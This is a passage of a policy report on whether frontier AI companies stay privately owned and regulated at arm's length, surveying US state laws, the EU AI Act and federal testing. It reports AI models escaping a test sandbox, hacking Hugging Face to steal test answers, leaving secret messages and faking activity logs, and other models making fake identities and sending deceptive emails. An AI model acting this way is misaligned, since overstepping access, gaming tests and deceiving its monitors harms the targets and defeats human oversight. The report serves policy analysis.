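# The forecast that frontier AI stays private under arm's-length regulation through AGI

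## What the forecast says and how it can be tested

A frontier developer, also called an AI lab, is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Training means running enormous amounts of data through specialized chips until the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, produce useful behavior. Very few organizations can afford it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a paper on institutions for governing AI, argues that if the costs of computing clusters and training runs reach tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, start-ups, universities and open-source projects will no longer be alternatives. The question is then what governments will do about the handful of companies that remain, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

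The forecast is that frontier AI developers will stay privately owned, and that governments will regulate them at arm's length, through the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI here means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people.

The forecast contains two claims. The first is that no state will take ownership of the companies. "Private" here means only that the state is not the owner, so Google's publicly traded parent, Alphabet, counts as private. The second is that governments will regulate the companies at arm's length. This means that officials apply published rules, tests and penalties from outside, while each company keeps its own managers and can take the state to court. Carmakers and food producers are already regulated this way. The ownership claim could come true while the regulation claim fails, and much of the disagreement over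 the future of AI companies, especially in the United States, is about that possibility.

### Which AGI?

How much the forecast claims depends on the definition of AGI. *Do we already have AGI?* (Todd, 2026) describes a scale from Google DeepMind researchers on which "competent" AGI beats the median skilled person across a wide range of non-physical tasks, "expert" AGI beats 90 percent of skilled people, and "superintelligent" AI beats everyone. The researchers' 2025 update rated the models of that time "emerging", one level below "competent". A document from METR, a research organization that measures what AI models can do, sets a demanding bar for AGI. The AI must be able to take over nearly all non-physical work and do it as well as an expert, including complicated projects that run for months. OpenAI declared in 2026 that the AGI era had begun. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said AGI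 was "sort of" here and also called it an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here experts disagree* (2026).

On a loose definition of AGI, the forecast has more or less come true already, since the developers are still private companies, so it tells us very little. On a demanding one, AGI may still be some way off, and before it arrives AI systems would take over months-long projects and give governments repeated reasons to intervene. The definition has also mattered financially. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) reported that, under the agreement Microsoft and OpenAI updated in October 2025, an expert panel has to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it has reached AGI. The forecast has no such panel. The definition given at the start, skilled people's level across most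 intellectual work, falls between the loose and demanding ones. It also seems fair to extend the test somewhat past AGI's arrival, because a government can react to AGI only once its officials believe that a company has built it.

### Between light rules and state ownership

Government involvement ranges from asking developers to publish some facts about their models, and leaving the rest to them, to nationalization, in which the state takes ownership or direct management. Cheng and Katzke (2024) call part of the range between these "soft nationalization", meaning the growth of state control over private developers through many separate measures, without a transfer of ownership. *Soft Nationalization* sorts the measures open to the US government into thirteen groups, from mild to drastic, and often cites a similar government measure in another American industry.

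| What the government does | Earlier American example |
|---|---|
| Requires reports on suspect uses of a product | Banks' suspicious activity reports |
| Stations its own staff at the company | Resident inspectors at nuclear plants |
| Requires permission before development or sale | Approval of new drugs |
| Appoints directors or executives | The mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, 2008 |
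| Takes a majority of the shares | General Motors, 2009 |
| Buys the whole company | The freight railroad Conrail, 1976 |

Cheng and Katzke expect the government to adopt these measures gradually, as security worries mount, until the line between regulation and nationalization blurs. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, set in late 2029, US intelligence learns that China is developing swarms of autonomous combat drones. Washington responds with security clearances for leading AI researchers, permits for advanced chips and government representatives on the developers' boards, but the companies' ownership does not change. The government buys a company outright only in the most extreme scenario, set in 2035, after a biotech start-up's AI has made it easy to design lethal viruses.

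The essay gives three reasons why the US government would stop short of buying the AI companies. First, policymakers would fear losing the American lead, because a takeover removes competitors, incentives and the variety of approaches that competition brings. It would also take a large ideological shift, since Washington has mostly moved toward private provision since the 1980s. Second, a takeover would be very difficult. Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion in 2024, and their AI work was tightly bound up with the rest of their business. Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, was worth about $3 trillion. Third, the government could probably meet its security goals with some combination of lesser measures, at much lower cost. Cheng and Katzke still leave total nationalization open as a last resort.

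Of these reasons, the ideological one looks weaker than it did. *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the free-market think tank R Street, reports that the Trump administration has taken equity stakes or "golden shares" in a dozen companies within a year, including Intel and U.S. Steel. Golden shares carry special rights, such as a veto over major decisions. Holding a minority stake in a chipmaker is very different from running an AI lab, but it suggests that Washington's reluctance to own companies has limits. The argument from lesser measures has held up best, but it creates a problem for the forecast. If officials can get what they want without buying a company, it stays private because regulation is no longer at arm's length.

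The term "soft nationalization" is also a problem. Readers of the essay objected that most American industries are heavily regulated without anyone calling them nationalized, even softly. The authors agreed that many of their milder measures, especially monitoring and oversight, do not deserve the label on their own. It fits better once the measures add up to the point where officials share in running the company.

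### Bostrom's investor-owned AGI

Cheng and Katzke predict what a government will do, while the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks which realistic arrangement would be best. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he describes a model in which one or more corporations develop AGI and their shares are open to buyers worldwide. Foreign governments could buy shares too, perhaps up to 20 percent for any one country. Investors' voting power need not match their share of the profit. In the paper's example, every share earns part of the profit, but one class carries one vote per share, another ten and another a thousand. The host government, presumably the United States, could still block an unsafe product or halt work on stronger models until the company met safety standards, but it would give up some of its present options for seizing the firm.

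Bostrom wants that promise to be hard to break. Officials could make public pledges or, better, write them into laws and treaties. The company could hold some of its intellectual property through foreign entities and spread its data centers over several countries. A more exotic idea is a cryptographic lock. A group of foreign countries would each send regular signed messages to the American data centers, which would shut down if too few arrived.

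The main argument for this is that property law already exists and people trust it, while a purpose-built international body might take years to negotiate. Wide shareholding also gives powerful people in many countries a personal reason to resist a seizure. Bostrom also argues from fairness, using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). The coefficient equals 1 minus twice the area under a curve of cumulative ownership. Suppose that Americans, 4.2 percent of the world's people, own a national AGI project in equal parts and everyone else owns nothing. The curve stays flat until the last 4.2 percent of the population and then climbs to 1, so the area is half of 0.042 and the coefficient is about 0.96. The paper's rough estimate for world stock ownership is 0.90 to 0.92. By this measure the national project is more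 unequal, even on the generous assumption that all Americans have an equal say in it.

That comparison works only if shares in AGI would be held about as widely as shares in general. They may not be. Anyone can buy stock in Alphabet or Meta, but, as the paper notes, a few people hold the controlling stakes in both.

Bostrom's model is a proposal rather than a forecast, and he offered it for comparison, without great conviction. He has called it "basically the status quo", then qualified that to something the status quo roughly approximates. Some of it reads as a warning, since locks and treaties against expropriation would be unnecessary if the danger were remote. Defense contractors have reduced that danger by lobbying and by placing factories in politically important districts. Bostrom thinks AGI companies may be more exposed, because they might earn spectacular profits while employing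 few people and be blamed for layoffs everywhere else.

The paper concedes more on arm's-length regulation. Drafting and vetting a rule takes time, and if AI went quickly from human level to far beyond it, any system that relied entirely on ordinary rule-making would fall behind. Bostrom compares the situation to a military campaign, which commanders have to run by judgment rather than by regulatory code. Effective oversight might then need an "unusually close coupling" of company and government, through regular meetings with a task force of senior officials, government representatives inside the firm, or a formal partnership.

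The defense industry shows what such closeness can look like under private ownership. The US government typically owns no part of Lockheed Martin or Northrop Grumman, but it is their main customer. It decides who gets a security clearance, restricts what the companies may share with foreigners, places its own employees in their facilities, and can use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to put its orders ahead of everyone else's. If an AGI company operated on those terms, the forecast would be right about ownership and very likely wrong about regulation.

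### Who expects or wants something else

The best-known rival prediction is Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecast of a government project modeled on the Manhattan Project. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) explores a similar scenario, in which the US government puts AGI development into a single project under its direct control. The government could keep everyone else out by monopolizing the necessary computing power, without formal nationalization. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* favors a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies, because a private firm and a single country both lose legitimacy once their decisions affect all of humanity.

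Several people want public ownership for its own sake. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) calls for expropriation and offers the owners "$20 and bus fare" in the subtitle. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders propose turning the two companies into public agencies if investors lose faith in them. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the government own half of each large AI company.

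Altman has reportedly floated a much smaller figure, a 5 percent stake in each leading developer for US sovereign funds (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*). Such a stake might give the companies some political protection. But *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) points out that a state that owns shares may also hesitate to investigate the firms it profits from. R Street rejects even small stakes and prefers broad taxes and generally applicable rules. It considers such stakes soft nationalization, using the term differently from Cheng and Katzke.

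The strongest challenge to the forecast, the Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026), agrees that American developers will stay private but expects them to operate more and more like strategic infrastructure. Reporting duties and model tests would come first, then government permission for some training runs and releases, then classified work and a government claim on the company's capacity. The government would seize a company only if all that failed or a crisis broke out. Relying on the US government's June 2026 order restricting an Anthropic model, the article argues that the fight is already much more about who has authority over the developers than about who owns them.

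### Four tests

Writers on all sides use "private", "regulated" and "nationalized" loosely enough that two of them could look at the same company in 2030 and each claim to have been right. The four tests below are the report's own, an attempt to make that harder:

1. Who owns and manages the company?
2. Does the state act by published rules that apply to every company in the same position?
3. Who decides whether to train a model and whether to release it?
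4. Can the company contest a decision in court?

The ownership test covers the first half of the forecast. It also covers management, because a small stake can give the government a lot of control. According to R Street, the Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. An AI company would still pass the test if the government held 5 percent of it and had no vote. If the government could veto the choice of chief executive, it would be much more doubtful that the company passed.

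The remaining tests cover arm's-length regulation, and they can give different results for the same law. Suppose Congress required a license for every new frontier model, much as drug law does for medicines. The rule would be public and general, and a company could appeal a refusal, but officials would decide which models reach the market. That is normal for drug companies but would be a large change for AI labs, and a test based only on whether the rules were published would not detect it.

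A right to sue matters only if the company can use it. The company needs a written decision to challenge, a judge who is allowed to see the evidence, and a ruling before the model is out of date. A company that relies on government contracts may never dare to sue.

All of this is a matter of degree, and a single event will rarely settle it. An emergency order that lapses after a few weeks is some evidence that regulation is not at arm's length, but repeated orders of this kind would be much stronger evidence.

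In an invented case set in 2029, a developer called Tern Labs trades on the Nasdaq. Its shareholders elect the board, its founder is still chief executive, and no public body owns shares. Two years earlier, a White House official began calling before each large training run, at first to ask about it and later to say whether it could start. No statute mentions the calls, and Tern's closest competitor gets different instructions. The official also decides which customers may have each finished model. Tern complies because federal agencies provide half its revenue. Its lawyers considered suing, but they found no written order to challenge, and the government had classified its reasons for the latest refusal. Tern's annual report still accurately describes it as an independent company owned by its shareholders.

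## State disclosure laws, audits and lawsuits

Three American states have passed laws aimed at frontier developers. California went first, and New York and Illinois copied much of its statute. All three leave the main decisions to the developer, which publishes a safety framework stating which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The state then holds the developer to that framework. These laws are the closest thing frontier AI has to textbook arm's-length regulation, because the rules are public, they cover every company above a certain size, and in California the state can collect a fine only by suing.

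### California's SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53) in September 2025. A year earlier, he had vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that bill would have required yearly outside audits and a kill switch.

SB 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the law's duties fall on large frontier developers.

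A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company decides that a model's capabilities have become dangerous, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects unreleased model weights from theft, and how it manages the risks of internal deployment, meaning its own use of its models. The statute sets no minimum standard for any of this, so a company could set very high danger thresholds and still comply, as long as it described and followed them. A company may also weaken its framework later, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change.

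A large developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments when it releases a new model. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

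A large developer sends the Governor's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of the risks from internal deployment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company picks. The public can't obtain these summaries under the state's public records law.

Developers of both sizes must report "critical safety incidents" to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event qualify:

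- theft of, tampering with or unauthorized access to model weights that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behavior, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

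The report can be very short. The state's form must have fields for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use.

SB 53 also forbids developers to retaliate against certain whistleblowers. If an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to their firing, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. This strong protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, says late amendments narrowed the coverage. An engineer who trains models and notices a problem may well not be covered, and would then have to rely on California's older, general whistleblower law.

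Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. The penalty section mentions only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer must report incidents but faces no fine under that section if it doesn't. No one routinely checks whether developers comply. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quotes Newsom's own assessment that the bill "does a little, not enough."

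### What New York and Illinois add

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and cuts the reporting time to 72 hours. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must register with the state. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* adds that the companies will fund the office that regulates them, in proportion to their size or activity, and must renew their disclosure statements every two years.

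New York's rulemaking power may matter more than its shorter deadline, which gets most of the attention. The new office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which can write regulations and consider additional reporting requirements without going back to the legislature. The office is tiny for now. It made its first full-time hire in September 2026, as Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. In November the state's attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

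New York's legislators initially proposed tougher rules. An early version of the bill required large developers to hire outside auditors, and the original maximum fines were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

Illinois revived mandatory audits in SB 315, signed in July 2026. Starting in 2028, developers with more than $500 million in revenue must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that neither California nor New York has a similar requirement. The auditor mainly checks whether the developer keeps its own commitments, so an audit can catch a company that ignores its safety framework but does much less about a framework that is too weak. The 72-hour reporting time for Illinois in the table comes from a pre-signing summary of the bill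 by the news aggregator Particle News.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From January 1, 2028 |
| Maximum fine, first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum fine, later violations | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |

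These fines alone give a developer almost no financial reason to delay a valuable model. The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's annualized revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November 2026. A first fine of $1 million under the RAISE Act would be 0.002 percent of that, and the $30 million in New York's original bill would have been 0.06 percent. However, a prosecutor could allege many violations at once, and a company publicly found to have broken a safety law might lose customers.

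### The European Union's version

The EU's AI Act has heavier penalties. Its duties for general-purpose AI models began to apply in August 2025. Every provider must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models, which the act treats as posing "systemic risk", must also test them, reduce the risks they find, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay".

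The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026, but models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the act's separate rules for high-risk AI systems to late 2027 and 2028. The Commission can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model and, if necessary, require a provider to withdraw it from the European market. Fines go up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum is $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times New York's maximum for a first violation.

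American officials may benefit too, because they could learn about an American model from the European Commission. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that the act allows the Commission to share confidential information with other countries under suitable agreements.

### One incident and its deadlines

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The researchers had switched off the filters that normally block risky cyber activity and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. The models exploited an unknown software flaw, got online, and broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, and OpenAI announced on July 21 that its models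 had carried it out.

If all three state laws had been in force, the incident had qualified, and OpenAI had discovered it on July 16, New York and Illinois would have required a report by July 19 and California by July 31. OpenAI's public announcement would have come two days after the first deadline and ten days before the second. If the incident had also put lives in imminent danger, California's 24-hour rule would have required a warning by July 17. The EU's standard sets no fixed deadline.

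The hack never triggered California's reporting deadline. At a legislative hearing on August 10, a senior official at the Office of Emergency Services said that it "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. The other two states would not have required a report either, because all three define a critical safety incident in the same way.

Arnold and Llerena had worked through that definition in July and found the answer less clear. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, which left only the category for deceptive models. They thought the incident had arguably happened outside a test designed to provoke it, because OpenAI was testing hacking skills on a set task and had not planned an attack on a real company. They were less sure about deception, because public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions.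 Materially increased catastrophic risk looked hardest to establish.

The evidence of deception has since strengthened. In late August, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, reported that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack. An official who had known this on August 10 might have found the deception category harder to dismiss, but the question of catastrophic risk would have remained.

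Arnold and Llerena argue that the law's definition is weak because officials need incident reports to find out whether an event points to a larger danger, yet the law requires a report only if the event has already shown one. They would require companies to report unexpected behavior and security failures even if no one has been hurt, and would let regulators revise the list of reportable incidents.

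### What the laws have produced so far

The public can see very little of what SB 53 has achieved in its first eleven months. The major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, according to the statute, and the main change is that violating those frameworks is now illegal. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

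The number of incident reports is not public either. The reports are confidential, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to start publishing anonymized yearly summaries until 2027. The first summary will probably omit the best-known incidents. Anthropic and Meta disclosed breakouts soon after OpenAI's, and none of the three triggered the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

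Enforcement has been just as hard to observe. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 with its GPT-5.3-Codex model. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said it believed it had complied, and that the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No fine under SB 53 appears to have followed.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) defends the law as a first step, meant to produce evidence about AI risks for later policy. So far, the law's most useful evidence has come from its failure to cover the Hugging Face incident. That failure helped persuade OpenAI to ask for a stronger SB 53 and showed California's officials a specific gap to fix.

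### The fight over preemption

A federal law on the same subject could displace these state laws, which is called preemption, and SB 53 expressly gives way where that happens. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. According to IAPP, the order relied on Justice Department lawsuits and on cutting federal broadband funding. It could not strike down a state law by itself. *From Transparency to Oversight*, a legal analysis on JD Supra, advised companies to assume that the California and New York requirements remained fully in force, because any challenge would need further action by an agency or a court.

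Congress has much more power over state AI laws, since it can preempt them by statute. A House draft of June 2026 included a three-year override of these laws. But by early December, Congress had three major proposals before it that would each create a federal regulator and leave stronger state laws in place, according to the newsletter Transformer. One likely reason is that the states have the only binding American rules written specifically for frontier developers. One of the three bills sets no binding federal safety standards, so adding an override would have removed the existing state duties and replaced them with little. The sponsor of another, Senator Adam Schiff, represents California.

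SB 53 also has two provisions that let state and federal rules coexist. First, the Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as its own, and a company that follows the federal rule then satisfies the state's. Second, and potentially more important for the forecast, SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. The federal government could therefore exempt one company from part of the law through the terms of a purchase, without a vote in Congress.

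### Lawsuits under older laws

State attorneys general don't need an AI statute to sue an AI company. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026, over alleged harms from ChatGPT. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally* lists ten counts, including deceptive trade practices, negligence, product liability and public nuisance. The state wants up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026), as well as damages and the surrender of profits. At that rate, 100 violations would match the RAISE Act's maximum fine for a first violation, and ChatGPT has so many users that the total could exceed it.

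By November, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over its chatbot's alleged effects on children and vulnerable adults (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). California's suit, filed on November 16, concerns frontier development more directly. Attorney General Rob Bonta had opened an investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition law and its nuisance statute. States have long used nuisance law against polluters and others whose conduct endangers a whole community.

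Bonta argues that the Hugging Face attack was entirely foreseeable, because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The suit asks a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that Bonta was singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The objection has some force, because a court order would bind only OpenAI. Anthropic and Meta, which had similar incidents, could carry on as before unless someone sued them too. But OpenAI can contest the evidence and appeal, as arm's-length regulation is supposed to allow.

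The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News reported in October that the agency was looking into possible consumer protection violations and wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards.

On November 12 Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy organization, and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal, they rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and on company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity. It would be surprising for a judge to halt development on that basis, but the suit shows how broadly a general statute might be applied when no specific one gives anyone the power to do so.

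### A dangerous model that has hurt nobody

A developer might finish a model able to guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, and use it only inside the company. Under SB 53, the company would include the danger in its next summary to the Office of Emergency Services. The office could pass reports of actual incidents to the governor or the federal government, but SB 53 gives it no authority to order the company to stop using the model. The attorney general could sue if the company misled the office or ignored its own framework, but if the company was honest and its framework allowed the use, it would have complied with the law.

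A lawsuit over unsafe conduct could reach that company even if it had fully followed its framework. Developers have a reason to be careful if they may have to pay for harm, and litigation can expose internal records that no disclosure law requires them to publish. Disclosure also helps prosecutors, who can compare a company's published promises with what it did. But compensation comes after the damage, and a company can't pay more than it has. If a model contributed to a pandemic, the damages could easily exceed the value of its developer. A judge can issue an injunction before anyone is hurt, but someone first has to learn of the danger and prove enough of it in court. California took about four months after OpenAI's announcement to file a complaint, even though the company had publicly admitted the attack.

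Officials in California now want powers to act sooner. On November 18, the governor's office announced recommendations that the state set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). They would also let the state order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. These are only proposals. The independent verification scheme that California has enacted, SB 813, is voluntary, according to the California State Senate.

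The power to order an emergency shutdown would fit the forecast reasonably well if the state rarely used it and a company could challenge the order in court. The cap would depart further from the forecast because it would give the state a continuing say in how a company uses AI for its own research. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 all leave that decision to the developer.

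## Voluntary testing and the White House accord

Congress has passed nothing like the three state laws, so the federal government has relied heavily on voluntary cooperation from developers. Developers let officials test new models before release. Six companies have also promised President Trump that they will monitor their models and hire outside auditors, but they face no fine if they break these promises.

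### How a government test works

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models for the US government. It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from August 2024, and it has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which Elon Musk founded, but it still had none with Meta.

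A test starts when a developer gives CAISI access to a model, usually before its public release. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. They do this because a finished chatbot will normally refuse to help with a cyberattack, and a tester who sees only refusals learns little about what the model could do for someone who bypassed its safeguards.

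CAISI's staff can bring in evaluators from other parts of the government, who also give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts. The evaluators look for capabilities and risks that bear on national security, not for everyday faults such as bad medical advice. Some tests can take place on classified systems, which are often the only place where the officials who know most about real weapons and hacking methods can discuss them.

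NIST's announcement set no standard test length or pass mark. The government learns what the model can do, and the developer hears about weaknesses and may fix them. NIST calls these fixes "voluntary product improvements". The agreements leave the decision to release the model with the company, though CAISI can test it again after release.

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unavailable to the public. This is good evidence that developers hand over their models, but it doesn't show that a test has ever changed or delayed one.

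Testing a model without its safeguards also carries risk. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that in July 2026, two models took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations during cybersecurity tests at Britain's AI Security Institute. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off key cyber safeguards. It is now building tighter network controls and real-time monitoring.

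### The order of June 2, 2026

A second route to a government test comes from the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that Trump signed on June 2. It gave officials 60 days to produce a secret benchmark and a voluntary framework.

The benchmark is a classified process for measuring how good a model is at advanced cyber work. Officials also had to choose the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, makes that decision after consulting White House and cybersecurity officials. The order mentions no other dangerous capability, so as written it would not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at designing biological viruses.

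Under the framework, a developer can do three things:

- ask the government whether a model still under development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners"
- choose those partners together with the government

The trusted partners get the model early so they can use it to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The order's examples of infrastructure operators are rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

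The length of the government's access was disputed. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, notes that a May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14. If a developer handed over a covered model on March 1, it could release the model to trusted partners by March 15 under the industry's proposal, by March 31 under the signed order and by May 30 under the draft. The public might wait longer in each case, because the 30-day limit covers only the period before the trusted partners get the model, and the order doesn't limit how long they can have it to themselves.

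The draft also left the Commerce Department out of the consultations, but the signed order included it. According to *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026), the final text was otherwise nearly identical to a version that leaked on May 22. Less than a month before the June order, NIST had described CAISI as the industry's primary point of contact for testing commercial AI. Yet the order had an intelligence agency, rather than Commerce, decide which models are covered.

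One clause, which bears almost directly on the forecast, states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. Officials therefore can't use that section as the legal basis for requiring permission. But another clause preserves whatever authority agencies already have under other laws, so the text doesn't rule out such a requirement altogether. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export-control law to restrict Anthropic's models.

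The order also states, as executive orders usually do, that it creates no rights anyone can enforce in court. If officials kept a model for 45 days, the developer couldn't sue them for breaking the order and would have to base any claim on a contract or another law.

### The unpublished framework

The administration said it had finished the framework by its August 1 deadline. But it would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). On August 4, officials reviewed it at the White House with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from people familiar with that meeting.

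Nolan pieced together the main terms. The framework reportedly applies to closed models, meaning those whose developers keep the weights to themselves, if they are state of the art and present a national security risk. One person familiar with the briefing said that officials had clearly defined neither of the last two conditions. Companies should submit a model when it is close to launch-ready, and officials from several parts of the administration review it. (By October a review process in the Commerce Department had handled top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, so Commerce seems to have ended up with much of the practical work.)

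The most surprising term is that during the review period, the model is supposed to stay in a high-security environment that logs access in detail, with only limited use by the developer's own employees. If the reports are right, this term restricts internal deployment, which SB 53 only requires companies to assess. The restriction may not have much effect, though, because a developer that submits a model shortly before launch could already have been using it internally for months.

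*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that open-weight models, which anyone can download, are exempt. On safety grounds this looks backwards. Testing before release matters more for an open model, because a company can patch or withdraw a closed model if a problem emerges later, but it can't recall weights that thousands of people have copied. The exemption makes more sense as a concession to the limits of a voluntary American program, since the open models that most worry U.S. officials come from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which are unlikely to volunteer.

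The exemption spares American developers of open models a wait of up to 30 days, which could help them catch up with the leaders. However, some of them told Nolan that customers might come to prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval.

### The accord and its deadlines

After the summer's hacking incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, Trump invited the industry's leaders to the White House. On September 29, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

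Unlike the June order, which covers what companies show the government, the accord covers how they supervise themselves. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of controls. The text gave no dates, but the companies agreed on some at a December 3 meeting with administration officials, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post) and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

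| Layer | What the company promised | Date |
|---|---|---|
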